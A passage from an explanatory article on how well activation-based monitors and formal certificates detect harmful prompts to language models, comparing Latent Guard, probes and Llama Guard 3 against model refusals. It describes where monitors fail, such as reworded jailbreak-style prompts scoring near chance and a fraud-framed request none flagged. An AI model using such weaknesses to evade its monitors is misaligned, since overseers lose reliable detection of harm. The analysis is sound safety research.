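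A monitor can catch more harm simply by flagging more prompts. To make the comparison fair, the researchers set each threshold so that the monitor flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%. Latent Guard, an existing monitor, compares a prompt's activations with the average activations of harmful and harmless training prompts. They applied it at two positions: the last token of the user's request and the last token before the model's reply. These are the median results over the 15 models:

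| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of request | 23% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 24% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 31% |
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

Just before the reply, Latent Guard beats the model's refusals by a median of seven percentage points across models. But at that position, the activations largely represent the model's decision whether to refuse. To separate this decision from a judgment about the prompt, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score that depends only on the prompt can't match both decisions, and their measure of agreement with each model's own decision is zero for any such score. For Latent Guard, the measure was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the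 reply. Of the 38 readers, every one that clearly beat the refusals also followed them closely.

Part of the gain also came from how the researchers counted refusals. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a standard refusal phrase, and as an answer if it didn't. An audit of 135 harmful prompts counted as answered found that only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers or refusals in different words.

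One harmless prompt asked for synonyms of "happy" that the writer could "murder" in an essay. Llama 3 8B answered it, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the end of the request, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma 3 12B refused it, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only just before the reply, where it repeated the model's mistake of treating the prompt as harmful. Gemma answered a request about fabricating invoices that was framed as fraud prevention, and none of the monitors in the comparison flagged it.

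These results affect how to interpret a certificate. Suppose a developer defines F by the activations just before the reply, labels it "harmful request", and proves that no input in X reaches it. The proof would mainly show that the model isn't inclined to refuse anything in X. If X contained harmful requests in persuasive wording, the proof would be evidence of a safety problem, even though the label makes it look reassuring.

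Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem, because all the activation monitors had an AUC of at least 0.998 on familiar types of prompts. On the reworded prompts, Latent Guard's median AUC at the end of the request was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that classifiers using sparse-autoencoder features also learn accidental patterns in their training datasets. Proofs that a labelled feature stays off, like those for GPT-2, therefore have the same weakness, no matter how closely the autoencoder reproduces the activations.

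### Several regions, margins and narrower claims

A developer can respond to missed harm by adding more flagged regions. This fits evidence that harmfulness isn't a single direction. *AlignTree* (2025) describes one refusal direction as capturing only some aspects of harmful prompts and adds classifiers with curved boundaries. The verifier can check each polyhedral region separately, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of regions. But false alarms accumulate, so fourteen regions that each flag 1% of harmless inputs may together flag up to 14%. Developers also need examples of a type of harm before they can draw a region for it, and Uehara and colleagues leave detecting new types to future work.

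Margins protect against a boundary that is slightly wrong. Suppose that the right weight vector for the behaviour is v, while the developer's probe uses w. For any activation vector h, the two scores differ by at most

‖v − w‖ ‖h‖.

If a proof shows that the probe's score, computed with direction w, stays below the threshold for every reachable activation vector h, the score computed with v also stays below it, provided the margin is more than the length of v − w times the length of the longest reachable h. If v and w have length 1 and point 10 degrees apart, the margin has to be about 0.17 times the length of the longest reachable h.

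A margin doesn't help when harmful and harmless activations overlap. Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard on harmful and harmless requests wrapped in the same kind of jailbreak wording. At its published threshold, the share of harmful requests it missed plus the share of harmless ones it flagged was between 0.78 and 0.96 in every model, where random guessing would give 1. Moving the threshold mostly reduces one error by increasing the other.

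The most reliable way to make F match the behaviour is to certify something narrower than "harm". In most language models, each token's score is a linear function of the final normalised activations, and a token is the top choice for the next word exactly when its score is higher than every other token's. A developer can therefore define F by linear inequalities so that it matches the event "the model's next token is this one" by definition. If a model controls software by printing command names, a proof could show that no input in X makes it start its reply with a particular forbidden command. The proof would not rule out the model doing the same damage with a different command, or using the forbidden one later in the reply.

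The condition on the inputs can still depend on a learned label. In the proof about Audi's driving network, the condition that the road bends right depended on one.
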